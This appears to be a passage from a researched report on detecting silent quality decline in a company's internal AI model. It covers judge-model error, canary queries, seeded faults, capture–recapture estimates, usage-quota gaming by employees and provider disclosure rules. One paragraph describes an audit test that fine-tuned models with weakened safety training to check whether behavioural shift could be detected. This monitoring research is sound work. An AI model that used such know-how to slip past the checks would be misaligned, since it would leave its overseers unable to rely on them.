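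Reviewers can also save effort by choosing which answers to score. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026), reviewers compare two versions of a model one question at a time and stop once the evidence shows the new version is better, worse or about the same. They can skip questions on which both versions give the same final answer. But they shouldn't skip questions just because the judge is confident. A common method that rarely checks such questions needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, because it had to allow for a rare but large mistake by the judge. After an alarm, Halden could use this approach to compare the current assistant with its spring configuration.

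### How judge errors shrink a decline

A judge model makes two kinds of error, which sensitivity and specificity describe. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate of good answers and the rate that the judge reports:

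reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the multiplier is 0.6, so a six-point decline in the true rate appears as a 3.6-point decline. The true rate falls from 90% in spring to 84% twelve weeks later, while the judge's measured rate falls from 84% to 80.4%.

Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel in a comparison over time as long as its error rates stay the same. The added term, 1 − specificity, does cancel, but the multiplier of 0.6 still shrinks the measured change. Halden can divide the measured change by 0.6 to estimate the real one, but that also enlarges the noise, so it doesn't speed up detection. With this judge, detecting a three-point fall takes about 6,500 answers on each side of the comparison instead of 1,570. The judge can score that many at little expense, but Halden's employees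 took six and a half weeks to ask that many questions.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the multiplier is small. When the multiplier is zero, correction is impossible. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a restaurant-ordering agent whose automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge's notes often described such defects, but the developers had never connected its quality scores to the gate, so a chart of the gate's results would have stayed flat however bad the agent became.

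A change in the judge can also look like a decline. Li had the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people had already labeled. When he switched the judge to another version, this check identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

### When the questions change

A shift toward harder questions can produce this same decline even if the assistant has not gotten worse. If the assistant gets 94% of policy questions and 74% of manual questions right, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 84% when the share of manual questions rises from 20% to 50%.

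A change in the mix of questions can also hide a decline. If both types get six points worse while the share of manual questions drops to 5%, the overall rate falls only to 87%. The fixed weights used for the log figures correct this, but a random sample of 200 would then contain only about ten manual questions, which would count for 20% of the result. The standard error would be about 3.5 points. Halden would do better to draw 160 policy questions and 40 manual questions every week, which would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points.

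A separate chart for each topic helps when only one topic is getting worse. In one of Li's tests with a mild decline in a single topic, the overall score did not trigger an alarm at any of three sampling rates, but monitoring by topic did. However, each extra chart adds false alarms, so the thresholds have to be higher.

### Comparing the channels

The table estimates how long each source of evidence would take to reveal the decline. Every row uses a cumulative sum chart with a false alarm every two to three years. The last column shows how many bad answers employees would have received by then, beyond the usual 100 a week.

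| Channel | Assumption | Average delay | Extra bad answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 nightly canaries | Pass rate starts at 90% and falls as fast as the real rate | 5 weeks | 75 |
| 60 nightly canaries | Pass rate falls half as fast | 8 weeks | 180 |
| 200 answers a week, scored by people | Random sample, stable mix of questions | 6 weeks | 105 |
| 50 answers a week, scored by people | Same | 10 weeks | 275 |
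| All 1,000 answers a week, scored by a judge | Multiplier of 0.6, unchanged judge | 6 weeks | 105 |
| Voluntary reports | Employees report 0.6% of bad answers | 6 months | 1,200 |

Canaries detect a decline fastest because they produce 420 answers a week and the questions never change. Their estimate is also the most likely to be wrong, because it assumes that the questions cover the subjects in decline. A random sample covers whatever employees ask, so 200 human-scored answers are probably the safest single choice if Halden can get that many scored. In theory, the judge does about as well, but only if it stays the same for months.

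Counting reports is a slow way to detect the decline because the expected number rises only from 0.6 to 0.96 a week, and a rise that small takes a long time to distinguish from chance. Investigating each report could be faster, since an employee would report the first bad answer caused by the decline after about seven weeks on average.

These are delays until an alarm, so the time that the engineers need to confirm the problem comes on top.

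### Seeding faults on purpose

Halden can check such estimates without giving employees wrong answers by degrading a separate copy of the assistant and seeing whether the monitoring detects the change. The engineers could delete some documents from the copy's index, restore an old travel policy, lower the reasoning effort or add a conflicting line to the prompt. They would then run the canaries on the copy and mix its answers, unlabeled, into the reviewers' weekly sample.

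Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, tested a betting method on three language models. They fine-tuned each model into ten versions with weakened safety training, then compared the toxicity of each version's answers with the original's. The method detected the change in even the least altered versions of the Llama model almost 80% of the time and raised false alarms on unchanged models less than 5% of the time. It usually needed hundreds of prompts. Users can also set a tolerance so that small, harmless changes don't count as detections.

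Seeded faults should come in several sizes, like Kaplan's known doses of harmful training data. Almost any monitoring will look good if the test includes only a missing index. To imitate the slow decline, Halden could take twelve weeks of stored answers and replace 0.5% of the good ones with bad ones in the first week, 1% in the second, and so on. If the alarm comes in week 11 instead of week 6, the reviewers may be missing bad answers, or the baseline may be wrong.

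The share of faults caught is an estimate. If Halden seeds 20 faults and catches 14, the detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The rate also applies only to faults like the seeded ones, so someone outside the team should choose which faults to seed, preferably from past incidents at Halden and other companies. User reports are harder to test, because volunteers who know that some answers are wrong will check more carefully than a technician trying to file his expenses.

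## How common silent degradation is

Seeding faults lets Halden measure how well its monitoring works, but not how often real faults occur. Blogs about AI engineering often claim that 91% of production language models drift within 90 days of deployment. That number probably comes from a study of much simpler models that forecast things like flight delays and stock prices. The better evidence on internal AI tools is more limited and doesn't give an overall percentage.

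### Where the 91% comes from

On April 9, 2026, tianpan.co's *The Model Upgrade Trap* stated the 91% figure as fact. tianpan.co's *The Six-Month Cliff* calls it "industry data" and lists a post by Mohit Verma among its references. In *Your LLM Is Lying to You Silently*, Verma credits the figure to the monitoring vendor InsightFinder and warns that nobody has independently verified the method. But in his opening lines he omits the warning and describes the models as "quietly degrading", a stronger claim than drift. By July 2026, tianpan.co's *The Model Upgrade That Broke Nothing the Tests Could See* attributed a similar claim, about "a large majority" of language model features, to "practitioner surveys".

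*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports the same percentage for conventional machine-learning models that predict a single number. The study used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, patient delays at four outpatient clinics, closing prices of 11 stocks, and temperature and humidity in Basel. It tested four standard methods on each dataset, from linear regression to a neural network, for a total of 128 combinations.

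For each combination, they simulated 20,000 deployments. They trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from a later date, and compared the two errors:

E = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ is the date on which the training data ended, and dT is the model's age in days. If E is 2, the error has doubled. Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations, but they don't state how far E had to rise to count as degradation, and they set no 90-day limit. One neural network was accurate for a year before its error rose sharply, and a few models hardly changed over several years.

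This result is striking for forecasting models, especially since the researchers had excluded datasets with abrupt changes, but it isn't evidence about language models in production. The study included no language models, provider updates or deployed products, and the researchers didn't choose the 128 combinations to represent systems in use. The mechanism also differs from most of the changes that worry companies, because in the simulations the model stayed the same while the world changed. The closest equivalent at Halden is the outdated travel policy, which the engineers can fix by updating the index.

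The evidence linking the two claims is circumstantial, because InsightFinder may have its own data that happen to give the same percentage, but it is easy to see how the claims could have merged. In April 2023, the monitoring vendor NannyML published *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023), which describes the study accurately under a headline that makes the finding sound universal. Another vendor, Fiddler AI, repeated the headline in *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*. Pan (2026), in *The AI Feature Lifecycle Decay Problem*, then put the 91% for machine-learning models a few paragraphs above a "90-day pattern" for language models, and anyone who combined the two would get the popular claim.

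Even if the 91% figure were accurate, it would mean little without a definition of drift. InsightFinder's chief executive, Helen Gu, told Tech Brew (2025) that drift is hard to detect because no single metric describes it. A sensitive enough test will find some change in almost any service within 90 days. By comparison, the 37 suspected changes at model providers imply that at most about one endpoint in five changed in that time, but that count used a strict rule that ignored small changes and the whole product layer.

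Numbers for detection delay spread in the same way. Verma writes that practitioners report 14 to 18 days between the start of degradation and the first complaint, but doesn't identify the practitioners. A course page by Lilly Tech Systems cites a 2025 industry survey with a median of 47 days for teams without automated monitoring and 3 days for teams with it. The page calls the survey "illustrative" in parentheses, so quoting the figures without that qualifier would present them as actual survey results.

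### Why incident databases can't settle it

Several organizations keep public databases of AI incidents, including the OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT. A company might look there for failures of internal tools, find few, and conclude that they are rare. That conclusion doesn't follow:

1. The databases learn about incidents largely from news coverage.
2. Journalists can cover a failure only if an outsider sees it or an insider talks about it.
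3. Outsiders rarely see an internal tool's bad answers, and insiders have little reason to publicize them.
4. The databases will therefore contain few of these failures, whether they are rare or common.

The first premise rests partly on a remark by a NIST workshop participant, quoted by Rao and colleagues, that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". One anonymous remark is weak evidence, and each database uses its own criteria. The second premise has exceptions, such as lawsuits and companies that publish their own mistakes. For the third, workshop participants mentioned a lack of incentives to report incidents and how much relevant information is proprietary.

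Small, scattered harm makes the problem worse. The NIST report cites research on how a database could record harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable in any single case. If forty Halden technicians file their expenses late because of the assistant, each has a minor dispute with payroll that no journalist would report.

Suppose a database lists five failures of internal tools in a year. If one failure in 100 gets into the database, there were 500 failures that year, but if only one in 10,000 does, there were 50,000. The count alone can't show which is closer, and an increase to ten the next year might only mean that journalists had become more interested. The failures that get recorded are also probably more dramatic than typical ones, such as a tool giving someone the wrong deadline. A low count is therefore no evidence that silent failures are rare, though none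 of this shows that they are common.

Outages are much easier to count than silent degradation. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarizes Ookla's analysis of reports on Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. US users filed 3.72 million reports about four AI assistants and two cloud platforms between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. Serious disruption days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. ChatGPT alone drew about 68,000 reports on December 2, 2025.

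Outages get so many reports because people can notice a missing answer without knowing what the right one would be. The counts of disruption days still need careful interpretation, because Ookla defined a disruption day as one with more than ten times the service's median number of daily reports over the whole period. Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, which kept its median low, so growth in its user base may explain some of its 39 disruption days in early 2026. ChatGPT had only two that quarter, although it accounted for four of the five days with the most reports in the AI assistant data.

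Downdetector would miss nearly everything that matters at Halden, because outsiders can't tell whether its assistant is down, let alone whether it is wrong.

### What one hospital found in its own tool

Organizations that examine their own tools can report failures that no outsider could have seen. Duke University's health system built Scout, an assistant that searches a patient's record and answers questions with a citation for every claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users gave Scout over eleven months and describes two silent defects.

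In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a prompt for hospital discharge summaries found that the model occasionally misread doses written out in words and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. The team told the model to copy medication information word for word and never to calculate doses. They added this rule to the prompt under evaluation, then to the saved version, and by June to Scout's system prompt, where it applied to every user.

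The team found the other defect during testing in May. Scout uses a subagent, a separate AI process, to collect evidence from the record. The software checked for evidence only once, when the subagent had finished. If the subagent failed after it had started to return evidence, Scout could in principle write its answer without supporting evidence. The team moved the check to just before Scout writes its answer and added two tests that run before every deployment. It also replaced its informal reporting channels, which had become too slow as use grew, with an error-reporting form inside the application.

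Neither defect is known to have harmed a patient. Yeh and colleagues report that no output affected by the dose error entered a patient's chart, because the clinicians caught the error before the discharge prompt went into clinical use. However, several hundred people already had access to Scout for other tasks, and the team later changed the system prompt, which suggests they thought those tasks could go wrong in the same way.

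Both defects were silent, but they weren't necessarily degradation. Scout may have misread doses from its first day. A company that finds such a fault in April can easily assume it began then, and can check only if it has kept earlier answers or an old version of the tool.

Readers can't calculate a failure rate from the paper because Yeh and colleagues, citing other priorities, did not compile a complete series of incidents. An earlier review of 187 of Scout's claims found none that were made up, but the true rate of fabrication could still be as high as 1.6% (at 95% confidence, if the claims were independent). Duke also checks some uses more closely than others. Only two of the 752 prompts that clinicians had saved for reuse had reached the approval level that requires ongoing automated fact-checking. To share a prompt with up to about 20 people, a local team has to evaluate at least 30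 runs. If a fault affected 2% of runs, there would be a 55% chance that it appeared in none of 30 runs.

In some uses, fewer people see the AI's output than with Scout. Stanford's comparable system, ChatEHR, is also available through programming interfaces for automating repetitive tasks, such as helping to place patients in the right care setting. According to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, these automations account for 60% of its use. If one overlooks a patient, there may be no wrong answer on screen for anyone to notice and report.

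Accounts like Duke's are good evidence that quiet faults occur in carefully run tools, and they show how people find them. They aren't evidence of how often other organizations have such faults. The organizations that look hardest will have the most to report, so a company with no known faults may have looked less hard.

### Studies of practice and surveys of managers

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build AI agents. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot, and employees were the main users of 52% of these systems. Some teams said they had started with employees because mistakes did less harm there and experts were on hand to catch them.

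Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions. Without fixed questions, it is hard to tell whether answers have become worse over time. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the output. People can catch mistakes they recognize at once, but the makers of an insurance agent learned of some errors only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

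The study also found evidence that model updates can disrupt an agent's workflow. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for that reason. But that team knew about the problem, and the study didn't measure how often agents got worse without anyone noticing. It does suggest that many teams would have trouble noticing.

Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed prevalence estimates. Companies decided whether to allow interviews, and many survey respondents probably came from the researchers' own networks. Teams with a neglected tool have little reason to volunteer, so monitoring is probably worse outside this sample.

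Surveys of executives are weaker evidence still, because executives can report only the failures that someone noticed and passed up to them. The results also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. For example, tianpan.co cites an unnamed survey in which 89% of organizations running AI agents said they had observability, but only 62% could inspect what their agents did at each step. Asking only the general question would make companies look much better prepared. Likewise, nearly every company could say yes to "Has an AI tool ever given worse answers after an update?", but only companies that eventually noticed a decline could say yes to "Did a decline go unnoticed for two weeks?"

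It also matters who pays for or promotes a survey. NannyML concluded from the 2022 study that companies must monitor every production model, and recommended its own product for doing so. But weak figures can spread without a vendor promoting them. In 2025, Forbes, Axios and Harvard Business Review repeated a figure from a study associated with MIT, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. On its podcast, 80,000 Hours called the study "incredibly weak" and said the headline misdescribed it. The study concerned whether AI projects paid off, so it couldn't have shown whether working tools got worse.

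To measure the actual rate of silent degradation, researchers would have to choose companies at random, draw stored answers from two dates, and have people score them without knowing which date each came from. This method would resemble the hospital audits that found unreported prescribing errors, but none of the studies described here used it.

### Estimating the faults that nobody caught

A single company can at least estimate how many of its own faults it has missed, using a method from biology called capture–recapture. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

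Suppose Halden counts distinct faults over a year, such as an outdated policy in the index or a broken HR lookup. Reviewers who read traces find 40, employees report 30, and 6 appear on both lists. Employees thus reported 6 of the 40 faults that the reviewers found, or 15%. If they reported the same share of all faults, their 30 reports are 15% of the total, which makes about 200. As a formula,

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

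where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each channel found and m is the number both found. Halden knows about 64 different faults (40 + 30 − 6), so roughly 136 would have escaped both channels.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the small number of faults that the lists share. If they had shared five faults instead of six, N would be 240, and with seven it would be 171. With a standard correction for small samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 115 to 330.

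Halden also has to match the lists correctly. Twelve complaints about the same outdated policy count as one fault. If the engineers miss two of the six matches, perhaps because an employee blamed the model for a retrieval fault, m falls to four and the estimate rises to 300. Attaching the trace to every report makes such mistakes less likely.

A larger problem is that the formula assumes the channels are independent, so that a fault the reviewers found is no more likely than any other to appear in an employee's report. This is almost never true of distinct faults, because reviewers and employees are both more likely to notice a fault that spoils 500 answers than one that spoils three, which may escape everyone.

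In the following made-up case, Halden actually has 400 faults. The two channels find faults independently of each other within the common group and within the rare group, but both find common faults more easily.

| Faults | Actual number | Found by reviewers | Reported by employees | Found by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 100 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| Rare | 300 | 10 | 10 | 0.3 on average |
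| All | 400 | 40 | 30 | About 6 |

The totals are the same as before, so Halden would again estimate about 200, half the true number. In general, if employees are r times as likely to report a fault that reviewers found as they are to report the average fault, the formula gives about 1/r of the true number, and here r is about 2.

Applying the formula to each group separately helps only partly. For the common faults, it gives 30 · 20 / 6 = 100, which is correct. For the rare ones, the two lists will usually share no faults, so the formula would divide by zero. A fault like Scout's dose error, which only specialists could recognize, might never appear in an ordinary employee's report.

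The estimate can also be too high. If reviewers skip traces that already have a help-desk ticket, to avoid duplicate work, the overlap might shrink from six faults to two, and the estimate would rise to 600. If they instead choose traces because someone complained about them, the overlap might double to 12, and the estimate would fall to 100. Reviewers should therefore draw their traces without looking at the reports, and the engineers should compare the lists only afterward.

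If Halden has matched the lists properly and kept the channels separate, the estimate of 200 is more likely to be too low than too high, because obvious faults tend to turn up in both channels. Canary queries could serve as a third channel, which would let Halden make a separate estimate from each of the three pairs. If the estimates differ widely, at least some of the channels are dependent, but even if they agree, all three channels may be missing the same rare faults.

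Halden doesn't need this method to estimate the share of bad answers, because the reviewers' random sample already provides that estimate. The overlap is useful for counting separate causes, which a random sample of answers can't do directly because it mostly turns up the common ones.

Halden should be careful about comparing the estimate from year to year, because employees' reporting habits change. Griot's *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* found that users of a hospital assistant gave less feedback in routine use than during the pilot. If Halden's employees reported half as many faults of every kind, the formula would still give about 200 (40 · 15 / 3), though with more uncertainty. But if they stopped reporting rare faults and reported only the 20 common ones, the estimate would fall by a third, to 133, even if Halden had fixed nothing.

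## Who has a reason to look: incentives and legal duties

Someone at Halden has to read the traces, write the canary queries and follow up the complaints. Companies plausibly put too little time into this work. A wrong answer usually wastes a few minutes of one employee's time, and customers, journalists and regulators don't see it. The team that runs the assistant would pay for the monitoring, but wrong answers take up other departments' time. Managers get credit for how many people use AI rather than for how good its answers are. An employee who complains spends a few more minutes and may get nothing in return. If all of this is true, a company can lose a lot of working time without anyone having much reason to find out.

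### A loss of 90 hours a day

Halden's employees have so far asked about 1,000 questions a week. Suppose the assistant becomes so popular that all 3,000 employees use it three times every working day. It then starts to get three percentage points more of the answers wrong, and each mistake takes 20 minutes to put right. The daily loss is

3,000 × 3 × 0.03 × 20 minutes = 5,400 minutes

or 90 hours, the working time of about twelve people. At $50 an hour and 225 working days a year, that is about $1 million a year.

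Each employee loses, on average, less than two minutes a day. A technician would get one extra wrong answer about every eleven working days. If a tenth of the answers were already wrong, he was getting one every three or four days, so he would hardly notice the increase.

The figure of 90 hours is also correct only if employees notice and correct every mistake. If they notice only 30%, as in the earlier example, they spend 27 hours a day on corrections, and the other 189 wrong answers go into expense claims, letters and pump repairs. Some will do no harm, but others will do far more harm than the loss of 20 minutes' work.

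Halden's accounts would not show any of this as a cost of the assistant. Salaries stay the same, and nobody records the time employees spend correcting answers. When payroll rejects more late claims, that looks like more work for payroll. The assistant may still be a success overall. If each use saves ten minutes on average before the decline, it saves 1,500 hours a day, and losing 90 of them leaves 1,410, which managers could still gladly report as a good result.

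The cost of monitoring, by contrast, is easy to see. Scoring 200 answers a week takes ten hours and costs about $26,000 a year, which probably comes out of the AI team's budget. The time that monitoring saves goes to the service, warranty and payroll departments.

### Targets for using AI

Good evidence from at least one company shows that management can reward employees for using a tool with little regard for what they use it for. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device maker that opened an internal assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025. After a month only 14.8% had tried it, so the chief executive's office required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

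The target got people to try the assistant, and 59.1% had used it by the end of June. But 31% of the queries under the target either had nothing to do with work or repeated, word for word, one of the employee's own queries from the same month. Of employees' monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no more than 220. Each of the last working days of the month accounted for 7% to 8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for a day in the first half.

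Some of the repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer. But Gong and colleagues point out that repeats clustered before the deadline and became rarer when the company lowered the target, although the assistant hadn't changed.

A quota like this also damages the evidence that monitoring depends on. Repeated questions normally suggest that employees are unhappy with the answers, but under a quota employees may repeat questions only to meet it. In a random sample of 200 answers, about 62 would come from repeated or off-task queries. The mix of questions would change toward the end of every month, which could move the quality score even if the assistant stayed the same. Usage figures would also stay high if the tool got worse, because employees who would otherwise give up on it have to keep using it.

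The company's software stored the text and time of every query. When branches reported that employees found the quota too time-consuming, headquarters cut it to 100 without first reviewing usage or the content of the queries. Companies evidently don't always read the logs they keep. But this decision was about the quota, and the company may have checked the quality of the answers at other times.

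Branches adopted the lower target at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. The switch reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, about 26 of which were repeated or off-task. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by about 7%, though that estimate comes from only eight branches. Some of the queries that had made adoption look strong were therefore a waste of time.

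This case also counts against the claim that employees gain nothing by complaining, since headquarters responded after three months. But the quota was easy to complain about, because everyone had the same burden every month and knew where it came from. A technician given one wrong deadline doesn't know whether anyone else got it too. Headquarters announced the change in a memo, but some branches took it as only a guideline, and fifteen branches were still enforcing the old target in December.

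Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard for AI use because of "tokenmaxxing", which means running up AI use to look productive. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the company revised its guidelines for software engineers in October 2026. In the guidelines, Amazon tells engineers that AI will be central to software development but that usage is not the goal, according to *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, from Tom's Hardware. Both companies corrected a bad target, so managers can learn from the problem. Two cases don't show how common such targets are, and neither shows that a usage target led a company to miss a decline in the quality of its tool.

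An obvious remedy is to judge the AI team on the share of acceptable answers instead of the number of queries. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) reports similar advice from behavioral psychologists that HR departments should first choose the outcomes they want. A quality target can also fail if the team fixes only the individual answers being tested, so someone outside the team should choose the sample and score it.

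### What practitioners told NIST

Participants in the 2025 NIST workshops made more general complaints about incentives. One told Rao and colleagues that customers have to want monitoring, or they have no incentive to pay for the extra feature. Another said that makers and deployers of AI lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people. Others described developers who want to "move fast and break things" even where mistakes have serious consequences.

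Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get rather than where the answer is likely to be. At Halden, the easily available data are query counts, response times and token costs, which a dashboard can show without anyone judging an answer. A company can track all of these and still not know whether the tool's answers about travel policy are correct.

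Several participants named cost as a barrier. One said that either monitoring has to become cheap enough to be practical or companies have to be willing to pay more for it. Computing costs are a concern for agents that work on long tasks, but Halden's nightly canary queries would cost only about $1,200 a year. Expertise may be harder to find than money, and one participant warned that organizations without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence".

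These are the opinions of people who chose to attend a workshop on monitoring, so they were probably more likely than most to think that companies neglect it. Their comments make the argument more credible, but they can't show how much companies spend on monitoring or how much they should.

### The company pays for its own mistakes

A serious objection is that if Halden still doesn't monitor the assistant, it may have correctly judged that monitoring isn't worth the money. A factory that pollutes a river has little reason of its own to stop, because the pollution harms other people. But Halden pays the salaries of the employees who together lose 90 hours a day, so it already has a strong reason to find out about the loss.

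Little monitoring is not necessarily too little, but the objection assumes that the company acts as one person who bears the whole loss and controls the whole budget. At Halden, the head of the AI team would have to spend money to save time in departments that don't report to her. The chief executive could override the departmental budgets, but only after learning about the loss, and without monitoring nobody has a figure to show her. The medical-device maker was losing working time to its own quota and learned of the problem from complaints, even though it had all the queries on file.

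Halden also doesn't bear the whole loss. If the assistant gives a technician the wrong deadline for a travel claim and payroll rejects the claim, he pays for the trip himself and Halden saves money. A customer who relies on a wrong warranty period may also lose money. So even a company that monitored as much as its own profits justified would monitor less than its employees and customers would want.

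The objection is strongest where the manager who controls the tool also has to deal with its failures. If the head of the warranty department paid for a warranty assistant from her own budget and her staff had to correct its mistakes, she would have good reason to check it.

### When monitoring isn't worth its price

Monitoring doesn't prevent faults. It helps the company end them sooner, and its yearly value in working hours is roughly

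V = f · w · n · d · c

where f is the number of faults a year, w is the number of weeks by which monitoring shortens each one, n is the number of questions a week, d is the extra share of wrong answers, and c is the time to repair each, in hours. Suppose Halden has one three-point fault a year and monitoring ends it four weeks sooner.

| | 1,000 questions a week | 45,000 questions a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
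| Extra wrong answers a week | 30 | 1,350 |
| Repair time a week | 10 hours | 450 hours |
| Time saved by ending the fault four weeks sooner | 40 hours | 1,800 hours |
| Time spent scoring 200 answers a week for a year | 520 hours | 520 hours |

With heavy use, the weekly review saves more than three times as much time as it takes. With 1,000 questions a week, it takes thirteen times as much time as it saves, and even ending the fault 20 weeks sooner would save only 200 hours. On these assumptions, Halden would break even at about 13,000 questions a week if monitoring ended the fault four weeks sooner, and at 2,600 if it ended the fault 20 weeks sooner. A larger gain is more plausible at a low volume, because a decline takes so long to notice when there are few user reports.

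The result depends heavily on how much harm a mistake does. If one in a hundred of the extra wrong answers did damage equal to 50 hours of work, as a bad promise to a customer might, the average loss per mistake would rise from 20 to about 50 minutes. The weekly review still wouldn't break even at 1,000 questions a week with a gain of four weeks, but it would come close with a gain of 20 weeks.

Detecting a fault is also worth little if the company can do little about it. If a company buys a finished assistant, can't change its settings and is in the first year of a three-year contract, it can't do much more than complain to the vendor or warn its employees. Careful scoring is also hard to justify for a tool that only suggests wording for emails, if employees read every draft before sending it.

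A small company still has a cheaper option than a weekly review. It can run canary queries on subjects where mistakes are expensive, investigate each user report, and score a larger sample only after a known change. That is probably the better choice for Halden at 1,000 questions a week.

### Why providers disclose changes or keep quiet

The provider often knows about a change before its customers do, and could save them much of the work by announcing it. But an announcement may invite complaints about faults that customers would otherwise have blamed on themselves, and may reveal how the provider runs its servers. Rao and colleagues cite research that lists legal exposure and trade secrets among the reasons against transparency. Since providers update their serving software often, customers who received a notice for every small change could also miss the few that matter.

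Honesty can also put a provider at a disadvantage. If two providers have the same fault and only one admits it, that provider looks worse until customers can detect the other's fault. Monitoring by customers makes silence riskier, particularly when they publish what they find. But a company that discovers a change and tells nobody leaves every other customer to discover it independently. The benefits of monitoring would extend well beyond the company that does it, which is another reason to expect companies to do too little.

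Reputation, by contrast, gives vendors a reason to disclose problems promptly. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes how Claude Code users got worse results for seven weeks before Anthropic explained why, and many assumed the problem was their own. LeadDev concludes that silence increases speculation and that developers need information during an incident, rather than a detailed account weeks later. Its claim that Anthropic "silently degraded" the tool fits only two of the three faults, because Anthropic had announced the third, a lower default effort level.

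Competition gives providers a similar reason to be open, because programmers can switch to another coding agent within a day. That pressure is probably weaker for an office assistant. Halden's employees can't choose another provider, they don't share their experiences with users at other companies, and moving the assistant to a new model takes weeks of testing. Some providers declined to explain suspected changes when researchers asked.

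A contract could fill part of the gap. The notice periods that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are for the retirement of models, and Anthropic's guarantee of fixed weights doesn't extend to the software around them. If Halden wants to hear about other changes, it should ask for that in its contract:

- advance notice of planned changes to the model, its default settings or the precision of its numbers
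- notice within two days of an emergency repair that affects answers
- access to the old version for at least a month after a switch, for comparison
- the exact model version in every response

A company of 3,000 people may have to accept the provider's standard terms, while a large bank has more room to negotiate. If Halden buys a finished assistant, the vendor must also agree to pass on the provider's notices. Halden would still need some monitoring of its own, because it can only tell that a provider has broken a promise to announce changes by noticing an unannounced change.

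### What the law requires in the European Union

None of the main AI rules in force in December 2026 requires Halden to check whether its assistant still gives the right travel deadline. The closest thing to such a duty is in Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to deployers of systems whose use the Act classes as high-risk. Deployers must monitor the system's operation according to its instructions for use. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, and employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

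These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that Annex III covers employment. The list includes AI that filters job applications, influences promotions or dismissals, assigns tasks based on personal traits, or evaluates employees' performance.

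An assistant that looks up expense rules is not on the list. But if Halden's HR department set up the same assistant to rank applicants or compare technicians for promotion, that use could be high-risk. Halden would then have to know what employees use the assistant for as well as how well it works. The Act also treats a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use as the system's provider, so Halden could have a provider's more extensive duties as well as a deployer's.

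The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly on or after that date. Public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. If Halden introduces a tool for ranking applicants in November 2027, the new duties won't apply to it unless its design changes significantly. Whether a new underlying model counts as a significant design change may depend on the case, so Halden would need a record of model changes to know whether the duties apply.

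The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, March 2026), published before the postponement, pointed out that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, although there was no standard method for detecting drift in systems whose answers vary. The delay may give time to develop one, but it also lets employers use AI for hiring for another year without these particular duties.

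Halden does have one duty that applies to ordinary assistants, which is to take measures to support its employees' AI literacy. Training could teach technicians to check a deadline against the linked policy, but the duty doesn't require the company to measure the assistant's answers. European privacy law also applies to the logs, mainly by limiting what Halden may keep.

### Banks, federal agencies and frontier developers in the United States

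American banks have had official guidance on monitoring their models since 2011, before they gave employees chatbots. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators jointly replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The revised guidance describes ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. It also advises banks to keep monitoring models they buy, even if the vendor won't share the code or data.

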